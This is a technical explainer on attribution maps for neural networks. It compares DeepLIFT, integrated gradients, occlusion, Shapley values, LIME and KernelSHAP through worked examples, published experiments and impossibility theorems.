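Suppose there are only two classes, "wolf" and "husky", and a patch contributes 3 to the "wolf" logit and 1 to the "husky" logit. The correction changes these contributions to +1 and −1. If a patch contributes 2 to both logits, the correction changes both contributions to 0.

### Turning one digit into another

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their CNN had two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and no pooling, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. The task was to erase pixels so that the network would classify one digit as another, for example by removing part of an 8 to leave a 3 or a 6.

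1. For each pixel, they subtracted its contribution to the target digit from its contribution to the original digit.
2. They ranked the pixels by this difference and erased those with the highest positive values, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image.
3. They measured how far the log-odds had shifted from the original digit towards the target.

DeepLIFT with RevealCancel produced larger shifts than the other backward methods over 1,000 test images of the original digit. The Rescale rule gave worse results than RevealCancel. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards negative signals and so distinguishes badly between classes. Integrated gradients and gradient × input did about equally well, which suggests that saturation and thresholds caused few problems on this dataset. RevealCancel's advantage may therefore come from how it handles opposing contributions.

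The test suits MNIST because an erased pixel turns black like the background and leaves no grey patch. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also both used a black baseline, so a closer match between baseline and erased pixels doesn't explain why DeepLIFT did better.

The comparison included only backward methods, so it doesn't show that DeepLIFT beats occlusion. Shrikumar and colleagues criticise occlusion for being slow and for missing saturated evidence. But testing it here would have taken little computation, since hiding each pixel of a digit in turn requires only 785 forward passes, including one for the unaltered image.

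The 2016 paper has much weaker evidence for photographs. It shows DeepLIFT maps beside gradient maps for a VGG16 network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel pictures in 200 classes, but doesn't measure which maps are more faithful.

### Finding planted patterns in DNA

The second experiment in the 2017 paper used artificial DNA, so the researchers knew which parts of each sequence determined its labels. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of two short patterns, or motifs, that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They trained a CNN to predict three labels for each sequence: whether it contained both motifs, whether it contained GATA1 and whether it contained TAL1.

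A good map should credit TAL1 for the TAL1 output but not for the GATA1 output. For the "both" output, it should credit both motifs, and more strongly when they occur together. The methods failed in different ways:

- Guided backpropagation, multiplied by the input, credited TAL1 even for the GATA1 output. It also failed to show that the two motifs worked together.
- Guided backpropagation and gradient × input gave suddenly higher scores once a stretch of DNA matched a motif moderately well, and so sometimes gave too much credit to weak matches. Shrikumar and colleagues attribute this to the jump at a threshold.
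- Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave TAL1 no positive credit for the "both" output, although the motif was present and necessary.

The missed TAL1 motifs resemble the minimum example because the "both" output also requires two things at once. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected these errors.

But using RevealCancel in every layer made the maps noisier. The cleanest maps came from using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the rest. Shrikumar and colleagues think this is because convolutional filters without a match receive mostly noise. On MNIST, RevealCancel had worked best in every layer. The best combination therefore depends on the network and the data, and an ordinary photograph has no planted pattern to check the maps against when choosing one.

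### Products and max-pooling

The three rules don't cover operations that multiply two changing signals. Such products occur in the gates of LSTMs, a type of network for sequences, and in the attention layers of transformers. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT gave no meaningful results for an LSTM, and they illustrate the problem with

h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (2, 1). The Rescale rule gives the first ReLU a multiplier of 0.5 and the second a multiplier of 1. Using ordinary slopes for the product gives x₁ a contribution of 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 and x₂ a contribution of 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. These contributions sum to 2, twice the actual change in the output.

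The 2016 version of DeepLIFT already contained a possible solution. For a product a·b, it uses the average of b's values on the baseline and the image as the multiplier for a, and vice versa. In the example, this halves both contributions and restores the correct total. Captum, a widely used library for explaining PyTorch networks, now applies this rule to products, following SHAP. Whether the problem occurs therefore depends largely on the software, and it doesn't occur in a CNN built only from convolutions, ReLUs and pooling.

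Max-pooling matters more for CNNs. Suppose one position in a pooling block has a value of 5 on the image and 0 on the baseline, while another has 1 on the image and 2 on the baseline. The block's output rises by 3, from 2 to 5. An ordinary gradient sends the whole signal to the first position, and multiplying it by that position's change in value gives a contribution of 5 instead of 3. Captum and SHAP give the position 3. When the output falls, they assign the change to the position that was largest on the baseline.

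According to kundajelab, the mismatch arises only if the baseline isn't uniform, and it hasn't caused noticeable problems in the lab's work. A black image avoids it, but a blurred photograph or a set of training images doesn't. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) compares several software packages on small untrained networks. The DeepSHAP results from innsight largely matched Captum's but differed from SHAP's, mainly because of max-pooling. DeepSHAP maps can therefore depend on the package, even with the same network, image and baselines.

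### Which rule the software uses

Most current software implements only the Rescale rule, although DeepLIFT got its best results in 2017 with RevealCancel. According to its documentation, Captum's *DeepLift* supports only Rescale, with RevealCancel planned for a later release. PyHealth, a library for medical models, also uses Rescale, as does SHAP for ordinary CNN layers.

Rescale is popular because it is easy to add to existing software. A program only has to replace the slope at each nonlinear function with a ratio and can leave the rest of backpropagation unchanged. RevealCancel also requires separating the positive and negative contributions from the previous layer. Koenen and Wright explain that this dependence on neighbouring layers makes RevealCancel hard to implement by this kind of substitution.

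The developers' own code includes RevealCancel, but they tested it with Keras 2.2.4 (2018) and TensorFlow 1.14 (2019). The open-source software directory ecosyste.ms dates the code's last update to around 2022. The *DeepLift* function in the R package innsight offers both rules.

The MNIST result for RevealCancel therefore doesn't apply to DeepLIFT maps from Captum. Captum splits the credit evenly between two signals when a network's code explicitly takes their minimum. But if a CNN has learned to compute the minimum with a ReLU, as in the earlier example, Captum applies Rescale and credits only the smaller input.

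Software can also fail to apply any rule to an unfamiliar layer. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for the genomics library tangermeme, demonstrates this with a network that has a custom nonlinear layer. The library at first treated the layer as linear, and the contributions missed the correct total by 0.66 to 1.40. Registering the layer as nonlinear reduced the error to about one ten-millionth. Captum can report the same error, and SHAP checks the sum by default. This check catches unsupported layers, but it can't detect when Rescale credits only one of two necessary inputs, because those contributions still add up correctly.

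## Why the methods disagree on the same network

Two correctly computed maps of the same network can disagree because features interact, meaning that what one region adds to the score depends on which other regions are visible. A map summarizes this varying contribution in one number per region, and the methods compute that number differently. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work.

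### Two bicycles, one map

Suppose a network recognises a bicycle only when both wheels are visible:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

As before, 1 means a visible wheel and 0 a hidden one. The output is 1 for the image (1, 1) and 0 for (1, 0), (0, 1) and the baseline (0, 0).

Suppose a network's output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are each 1 if a wheel is visible and 0 if it is hidden. With both wheels visible, hiding either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each wheel 1, and the two values add up to twice the output. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient with respect to each wheel is 0 on the first half of the line and 1 on the second, so each wheel gets 0.5. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same result, because the ReLU's input rises by 2 (from −1 to 1) while its output rises by 1. The integrated gradients and DeepLIFT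 maps are complete, meaning their values sum to the change in output, but 0.5 understates the effect of removing one wheel, which lowers the output by 1.

The paper that introduced DeepLIFT illustrates saturation with the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). Suppose each input is 1 when one of a vehicle's two wheels is visible and 0 when it is hidden. Either wheel alone is enough to bring the output to 1, so when both are visible, hiding one doesn't change the output, and occlusion gives each wheel a score of 0. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients compare the image with a baseline in which both inputs are 0, and they give each wheel 0.5.

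Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT produce the same map for a network that needs both wheels and for one that needs only one. Occlusion distinguishes the two networks, but its values don't add up to the output for either network.

### One formula for five methods

Ancona and colleagues showed that five methods can share one form:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (a slope of the score with respect to xᵢ)

The methods use different slopes. ε-LRP and DeepLIFT use ordinary backpropagation but replace each nonlinear function's slope with a ratio. In the table, z is the input to a nonlinear function f, and z′ is the value of that input when the network is given the baseline.

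| Method | Slope | Both wheels needed | Either wheel enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Slope at the image | 1 each | 0 each |
| ε-LRP | Uses f(z)/z at each nonlinear function | 1 each | 0 each |
| Single-feature occlusion | Average while only xᵢ changes from 0 to its actual value | 1 each | 0 each |
| Integrated gradients | Average while all inputs change together | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
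| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Uses [f(z) − f(z′)]/(z − z′) at each nonlinear function | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

The methods disagree here because some keep one wheel in place while measuring the effect of the other, while others introduce both wheels together. The difference between hiding pixels and propagating signals backward does not fully explain the disagreement, since occlusion agrees with gradient × input in this example.

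The five methods give identical maps when the network is linear, because the slope is then the same everywhere. In ReLU networks, ε-LRP matches gradient × input, with or without biases. ε-LRP also matches DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinear function outputs 0 for an input of 0, as ReLU and tanh do.

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) added integrated gradients to this list. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input value doubles the score, so the gradient is the same all along the line from zero to the image. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline therefore equals gradient × input, even though the network isn't linear. All four backward methods produce the same map in such a network, but occlusion can still differ. The network that computed the smaller of 5 and 3 had no biases, and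 the backward methods assigned 0 to the 5 and 3 to the 3, while occlusion assigned 3 to each.

With biases, DeepLIFT only approximates integrated gradients, because multiplying the average slopes of successive layers doesn't generally give the average slope of the whole network. Take

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 1)

with inputs (2, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). The output is 1. DeepLIFT gives 0.5 to each input. On the straight line used by integrated gradients, the outer ReLU is active only for the last third, so x₁ gets 2 × ⅓ = ⅔ and x₂ gets ⅓.

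Maps can also disagree when features don't interact at all. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on 2,000 artificial records generated by

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

where X₂ averages 2. The gradient for X₂ was close to 1 on every record. Its contribution should average 2 against a baseline of zero, but 0 against a baseline of feature averages. Koenen and Wright conclude that the disagreement between methods comes mainly from how they measure effects, and not from differences in quality. Their data were tables, but image maps depend on the same choices, so a fair comparison of two maps has to use the same baseline and the same output.

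### Why one number per pixel is not enough

Ancona and colleagues turned the problem into a test called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every group T of n features, the attributions add up to the drop in the score when the whole group is removed:

Σᵢ Rᵢ (over the features in T) = S(x) − S(x with T removed)

This is the definition of single-feature occlusion when n = 1, and it is completeness when n = N, the number of features.

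When both wheels are needed, Sensitivity-1 requires R₁ = 1 and R₂ = 1, but Sensitivity-2 requires R₁ + R₂ = 1. When either wheel is enough, Sensitivity-1 requires R₁ = 0 and R₂ = 0, but Sensitivity-2 still requires R₁ + R₂ = 1. The two requirements contradict each other in both networks, so no attribution method can meet both.

Ancona and colleagues show that the five methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the network behaves linearly. If removing two features together has a different effect from the sum of removing each alone, no method that gives each feature a single number can satisfy Sensitivity-n for both n = 1 and n = 2. Curvature without interaction doesn't force every method to fail. The function x₁² + x₂ is curved, but its inputs don't interact, so occlusion and integrated gradients satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. Gradient × input still fails because it gives x₁ twice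 its contribution.

### How closely the methods come in practice

Since no method can pass for every n, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes:

1. For each input and each value of n, they chose 100 random groups of n features.
2. They set each group to zero and recorded the drop in the score.
3. They calculated the correlation between these drops and the sums of the groups' attributions.
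4. They averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs per dataset, with n ranging from 1 to about 80% of the features.

The image networks included small ones for MNIST digits, a simple CNN for CIFAR-10, and Inception V3, a large CNN for ImageNet. Two other networks classified film reviews.

Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew in every experiment. For larger groups of features, the researchers recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP, which better capture the features' joint effect. DeepLIFT gave results close to those of integrated gradients, except on a film-review network that multiplied signals together. All the methods agreed on a second, very shallow film-review network, where the correlation was near its maximum for almost every n. This suggests that each word contributed almost independently of its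 context. On Inception V3, the backward methods often failed to predict whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

Occlusion's correlation is perfect at n = 1 by definition, so its decline as n increased is more informative. That decline doesn't apply directly to ordinary occlusion maps, because this version removed one pixel at a time, while a sliding patch removes many neighbouring pixels together and measures their joint effect. The random groups were also scattered over the image, and scattered removals are the most likely to confuse a CNN. Correlation also ignores scale, so a map that doubled every contribution would get the same score.

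Occlusion and integrated gradients can each be right for a different number of removed pixels, as a test on one handwritten zero shows. Integrated gradients gave high values to the empty centre of the digit, while occlusion did not. The researchers then removed pixels in the order each map ranked them. Removing occlusion's top pixels changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. The researchers suggest that no single pixel in the centre matters much, although many together do. They removed a pixel by setting it to 0, on a scale where the background was −1 and the strokes were 1. This put grey dots in the hole of the zero, which helps explain why an empty area could matter.

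### How fourteen methods share out interactions

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, describe what each method does with an interaction. They split the score into three parts:

S(x) = S(x′) + Σᵢ ψᵢ + Σ_T J(T)

The independent effect ψᵢ is what feature i adds to the baseline on its own. The interaction effect J(T) is what the features in a group T add only when all of them are present. For two features,

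J = S(both) − S(only 1) − S(only 2) + S(neither)

When the network needs both wheels, each ψ is 0 and J is +1. When either wheel is enough, each ψ is 1 and J is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second wheel adds nothing to the score once the first is present. Occlusion gives each wheel ψ + J, which is 1 when both are needed and 0 when either is enough. The Shapley value gives each wheel ψ + J/2, which is 0.5 in both cases.

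The paper's own example is a classifier for study rooms:

f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

The output is 5 when all three objects are present. The book contributes 3 on its own, and the three together add an interaction of 2. Shapley values split the interaction evenly, so the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and lamp get ⅔ each. Occlusion gives each object the whole interaction, so the book gets 5 and the desk and lamp get 2 each, for a total of 9.

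Deng and colleagues describe the other methods using a Taylor expansion, which expresses the network's output as a sum of products of the inputs' differences from the baseline. A feature's degree in a product is the power to which it is raised. Integrated gradients divides each product among its features in proportion to their degrees, so for x₁²·x₂·x₃² the shares are 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Shapley values divide it equally, giving each feature 1/3.

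Under three proposed principles for a faithful division, a map should account for almost the whole function, credit effects only to the features involved, and divide each effect into shares that add up to it.

| Methods | What happens to an interaction effect | Principle broken |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature occlusion, prediction difference analysis | Every member gets all of it | Shares add up to too much |
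| Patch occlusion | Every pixel in a patch gets all of it if any pixel in the patch takes part | Shares add up to too much; credits uninvolved pixels |
| Shapley values, DeepSHAP | Members get equal shares | None |
| Integrated gradients, expected gradients (its average over many baselines), DeepLIFT with Rescale | Members get shares by degree | None |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | Positive and negative inputs each get half of an interaction between them | None |
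| αβ-LRP, deep Taylor decomposition (a version that keeps only positive contributions) | Some of it can go to non-members | Credits uninvolved features |
| Gradient × input, ε-LRP, Grad-CAM | The method treats the function as linear | Leaves out part of the function |

Patch size changes an occlusion map partly because every pixel in a patch receives the patch's whole value. That value includes the independent effects of all the patch's pixels and every interaction that involves at least one of them.

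The last row can mislead, because a linear approximation can still reflect the network's interactions. Gradient × input calculates its slopes at the image, where all three study-room objects are present, so it gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, as occlusion does.

The three principles don't settle which map to use. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy them, yet neither distinguishes the two bicycle networks. Deng and colleagues say that a method satisfying the principles is not necessarily ideal. They also suggest that Shapley values may suit images better, because integrated gradients tends to give brighter pixels a larger share of an interaction. For the earlier example y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), with inputs 3 and 1, integrated gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, while Shapley values give 0.5 each.

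The Taylor analysis has limits for CNNs. A ReLU has a corner, where a Taylor expansion doesn't exist, so the analysis replaces the ReLU with a smooth approximation. For most of the methods that pass credit back layer by layer, the results describe only one step between neighbouring layers. The numerical check covered seven methods on small MNIST models and found errors of at most 2.7%. Its baseline was the input plus random noise, which is an easier case than a black baseline if the noise is small.

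The formulas also make some disagreements useful. With the same baseline, occlusion minus the Shapley value for feature i equals

Σ_T (1 − 1/|T|) · J(T), over all groups T that contain i

The occlusion score minus the gradient-based score is +0.5 for each wheel when both are needed and −0.5 when either is enough. So a region that scores higher under occlusion tends to depend on other regions, while one that scores lower tends to duplicate them. Positive and negative interactions can cancel, so a difference of zero doesn't rule them out. Sarpong and Commey argue that when methods have different specifications, such as different paths, their disagreement reflects those choices and not the model. That seems too strong here, since the two methods would agree if the network had no interactions.

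### What complete maps cannot reveal

People often read an attribution as a prediction of what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing at this. A method is linear in this sense if, when the score is a sum of separate functions of single features, it gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

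A single pixel is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose its value is 1 and its baseline is 0. Completeness fixes its attribution at f(1) − f(0). Now consider three functions with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1:

- One rises steadily, so brightening the pixel raises the score.
- Another climbs to 1.1 at a pixel value of 0.9 and falls from there on, so brightening the pixel lowers the score.
- The last reaches 1 at a pixel value of 0.9 and then stays flat, so brightening the pixel changes nothing.

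The pixel gets an attribution of 1 in all three cases.

The theorem covers any feature and any two ways in which the score might respond to small changes in it. Someone who sees only the feature's attributions has to decide which response the network has. Let p₀ be the worst-case chance of a correct answer when the network has the first response, and p₁ the worst-case chance when it has the second. Then

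p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1

Flipping a coin already achieves ½ + ½.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of the small changes in question. It also assumes that the set of possible networks can combine any response near the image with simple bends farther away, as in the three functions above. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

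Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem also occurs in a simple family of functions, a·xⁿ − x, where a is random and n is at least 2. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 contradicts the true slope between 25% and 50% of the time. This partly answers the objection that training may rarely produce such awkward functions.

They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and varied single features by up to 10% of their range on 20 test examples. They then checked whether the attributions predicted which way the output changed and whether the feature had an unusually large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on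 images. The image test measured the effects of individual pixels, so it provides little evidence about whether a map identifies the right region.

The theorem leaves contributions relative to a baseline intact, and finding the regions that drove a decision is a question about contributions. But even then, an attribution of zero doesn't mean that removing the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that read Shapley values near zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival outcome. A small function shows why this can fail:

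f = −0.5·x₁ + x₁·x₂

At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley value and integrated gradients both give x₁ an attribution of exactly 0, even though setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.

All the usual methods still recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the plain gradient reliably describes the response to a small enough change. The theorem doesn't apply to occlusion, which isn't complete, but occlusion directly measures only the effect of replacing a region with a particular fill. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju proved a related theorem that such perturbation-based explanations will fail to match the model in some neighbourhood.

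Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then testing it by running the network on altered inputs. Suppose the score can change by at most L per unit of change in a pixel, and the pixel can rise by up to δ. If some rise within that range changes the score by at least ε, then n random trials detect this with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give a 92% chance of detection. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can change together. For a ten-pixel watermark, the researchers estimate that about 20,000 runs would give an over 90% chance of detection, with no false alarms.

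## Explaining the network through a simpler proxy model

Running a network on thousands of altered copies of an image produces a list of masks and scores that is too long to read as an explanation. A proxy model condenses the list into a simple formula, usually a weighted sum with one coefficient per image region. The fitted formula approximates the network near that image, and its coefficients form the attribution map.

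### LIME step by step

The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe how the standard software explains a photograph:

1. Cut the photograph into d superpixels, often around 100. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels that are close in both position and colour.
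2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, every superpixel has a 50% chance of staying visible, and its own average colour replaces it if it doesn't. Record zⱼ = 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is hidden.
3. Run the network on each copy and record the score y.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. A copy with a fraction t of its superpixels hidden gets the weight π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²), with ν = 0.25.
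5. Find the constant β₀ and the coefficients βⱼ that minimise

Σ π · (y − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ βⱼ²

where the first sum runs over the copies and the last term discourages large coefficients.

6. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

The original version was also sparse, using at most K superpixels. It chose them with the lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then refitted the formula to those alone. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 to explain how Google's Inception network classified a picture of an acoustic guitar and a Labrador. The network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 32%, "acoustic guitar" 24% and "Labrador" 21%. The map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have.

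Calling the proxy "local" is misleading for images, because it describes the network's behaviour when about half of the picture is missing. With 72 superpixels, about 95% of the copies have between 28 and 44 of them hidden, and get weights between 0.68 and 0.32. A copy with only two or three hidden superpixels would get a weight near 1, but such copies almost never occur. Jain and colleagues found that blacking out about half of the picture made a ResNet-50 classify images as crossword puzzles. The software fills hidden superpixels with average colours, which are milder than black. Another remedy is to hide fewer superpixels. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses 1,200 copies per image and keeps each superpixel with a probability of 70%.

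### What the coefficients measure

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. If all copies have equal weight, these values are

βⱼ = 2 · (average score with superpixel j visible − average score over all copies)

RISE maps show the first of these averages, so the two methods would rank the superpixels identically if they used the same masks and fill.

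For the bicycle that needs both wheels, the average score is 0.5 with the front wheel visible and 0.25 overall, so the front wheel gets 0.5. For the bicycle that needs only one wheel, the averages are 1 and 0.75, and the front wheel again gets 0.5. The fitted formulas do differ:

- Both wheels needed: −0.25 + 0.5·z₁ + 0.5·z₂
- Either wheel enough: 0.25 + 0.5·z₁ + 0.5·z₂

But the map leaves out the constant, which is the only difference between the formulas. The formulas also give the wrong output for the unaltered picture. They predict 0.75 and 1.25, but the network outputs 1 in both cases.

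How superpixels divide a piece of evidence also affects the credit it gets. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel in a given shape is lit. If the shape spans p superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), and experiments on a handwritten digit with 1,000 copies matched this prediction. A shape inside one superpixel gets a coefficient of 1, but if it is spread over five, each gets 0.0625, or about 0.31 in total. A finer segmentation can therefore make the same evidence look much weaker.

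### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP fits the same kind of formula with different weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the regression covers all 2ᵈ masks, has no penalty term, and gives a mask with k visible superpixels the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k superpixels out of d. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d. Sarpong and Commey explain that the software treats these two masks as strict conditions: the constant must equal the score for the fully hidden image, and the constant plus all the coefficients must equal the score for the full image. This makes the map complete.

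With ten superpixels, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a mask that shows one or nine of them, and about 0.0014 to a mask that shows five. It therefore weights nearly empty images as heavily as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives more weight to nearly complete ones. For the shape spread over five superpixels, KernelSHAP gives each of the five an attribution of 0.2, for a total of 1.

Lundberg and Lee say that LIME chooses its weights heuristically, which can violate completeness or consistency (the rule that a feature's attribution must not fall when its contribution grows). *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that LIME's and KernelSHAP's weights divide non-linear effects differently, so the choice matters in practice. Neither set of weights corrects for a bad fill, because KernelSHAP computes Shapley values from whatever scores the altered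 images produce.

### Fit and simplicity

*Why Should I Trust You?* treats the choice of a proxy as a trade-off. The best proxy g for a network f minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the weighted prediction error and Ω measures the proxy's complexity, for instance by counting its non-zero coefficients. Simplicity matters because people have to connect the explanation to the prediction in their heads. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that a complex proxy only moves the problem of interpretation one step further on.

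A more flexible proxy usually fits better. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), a non-linear proxy had lower errors than LIME on tabular data. In the bicycle example, adding the product z₁·z₂ to the formula would make the fit perfect. But 72 superpixels form 2,556 pairs, and a map that gives each superpixel one value can't show a coefficient for a pair.

A common measure of fit is R², which is 1 minus the proxy's squared error divided by the squared error of the best constant prediction. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes that 1 is a perfect fit and a negative value means the proxy does worse than a constant. With equal weights, R² is 0.67 for either bicycle and only 0.16 for the shape spread over five superpixels, even though LIME credits exactly the right five. A low R² therefore shows that the regions interact strongly, but the map may still mark the right ones.

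The proxy's fit should be tested on masks that weren't used to fit it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, note that to their knowledge LIME's implementations don't set any aside, so the proxy can overfit. With 100 coefficients and 1,000 masked copies, even scores unrelated to the masks would give an R² of about 0.1 on the copies used for fitting.

A proxy can also score well on average but fit poorly close to the input being explained. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small network to separate two classes of points in a plane and picked 50 points near the boundary between them. For each one, he fitted a logistic proxy to 3,000 randomly shifted copies and tested it on 4,500 new ones. His score was nearly the same as R², with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no improvement on a constant. The average score was 0.742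 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.258 close to the chosen point. With the random shifts he used, only about 4% of the test copies fall that close, so they barely affect the overall score. The problem is more extreme with LIME's 1,000 half-hidden photographs, because even fewer of them are close to the original.

### Different maps from repeated runs

LIME hides superpixels at random, so two runs on the same image can give different maps. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this by keeping the superpixels fixed, repeating LIME with new masks and averaging the rank correlation between every pair of runs. Lindl and colleagues ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the rankings of the ten most important superpixels. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), ordinary LIME averaged 0.889. Agreement fell to 0.852 when the inpainting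 network LaMa filled in the hidden superpixels and to 0.723 with DeepFill. Lindl and colleagues suggest that this is partly because what an inpainting network draws in one superpixel depends on which others are hidden.

More copies reduce this kind of instability, but they don't help with the choice of superpixels. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared four segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that the highlighted areas varied strongly between them. LIME's default, quickshift, agreed least with the areas people marked. This agreement measures plausibility, but the variation between algorithms is a problem whichever map is most faithful. According to the review *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), users can't tell whether unstable explanations come from the method or from the network.

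Burger found another kind of instability in proxies for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on census data. Changing how he sampled the altered records changed the proxies' coefficients, but had no comparable effect on how well they predicted the forest's output on held-out records. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee correct coefficients.

### Right predictions for different reasons

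A proxy can match a network's outputs while relying on different features. Suppose a network recognises wolves by the snow, and every wolf in the data stands in snow. A proxy that uses only the animal's ears would match the network's output on every photograph. LIME partly avoids this problem by hiding the snow and the ears independently, so some copies of the photograph show one without the other. This doesn't work if a single superpixel contains both.

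A proxy trained on unaltered examples has no such protection. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studied whether open language models can stand in for closed ones, and found that models that agree in their predictions do not necessarily agree in their attributions. It recommends validating a proxy on the kind of analysis it will be used for, which for an attribution map means comparing attributions as well as outputs.

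In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict numbers and found that linear proxies could match a network closely yet miss the small part of its behaviour that made it more accurate than simpler models. Some of these proxies predicted the real outcomes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Eight methods as fitted proxies

Han and colleagues showed that occlusion and several gradient methods can also be described as fitting a linear proxy, although nobody designed them that way. In their framework, an explanation of the network f at the image x₀ is the simple model

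g* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), with ξ drawn from Z

G is the set of allowed simple models, here the linear ones, and ξ is a random change to the image. The neighbourhood Z determines which changes occur and how often, and the loss ℓ measures the mismatch between the network and the proxy.

Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP all multiply the image by masks of zeros and ones and use squared error as the loss. LIME draws its masks according to its closeness weights, and KernelSHAP according to the Shapley weights. Occlusion selects one region at a time, and its proxy predicts how much the score drops when that region is removed.

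Four gradient methods use a loss that compares slopes instead of outputs. A linear proxy has the same slopes w everywhere, so for n altered images the loss is

(1/n) · Σₖ ‖∇f(x₀ + ξₖ) − w‖²

The average of a set of values minimises the sum of squared distances to them, so the best w is the average gradient. If the changes are random noise added to every pixel, this average is SmoothGrad, which approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. Multiplying the whole image by a random number between 0 and 1, which dims it towards a black baseline, gives integrated gradients. If that number stays very close to 1, the result is gradient × input.

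The eighth method, C-LIME, adds the same noise as SmoothGrad but fits a linear model to the network's outputs by minimizing squared error, as LIME does. With enough samples, it produces the same map as SmoothGrad without computing any gradients. The choice of neighbourhood can therefore matter more than whether a method uses backpropagation.

The framework fits the masking methods less well. Han and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's proxy doesn't strictly approximate the network's function, because the proxy takes on/off switches as inputs while the network takes pixel values.

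### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood unless the network is as simple as the proxy. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss, over all inputs, that any proxy model in the class G can achieve in approximating the network f. However well an explanation g* fits one neighbourhood, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G).

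In the proof, that neighbourhood consists of the images on the straight line from x₀ to the input where g* is most wrong, including that input. The loss of g* at that input can't be below d(f, G), because no model in G has a smaller worst-case loss.

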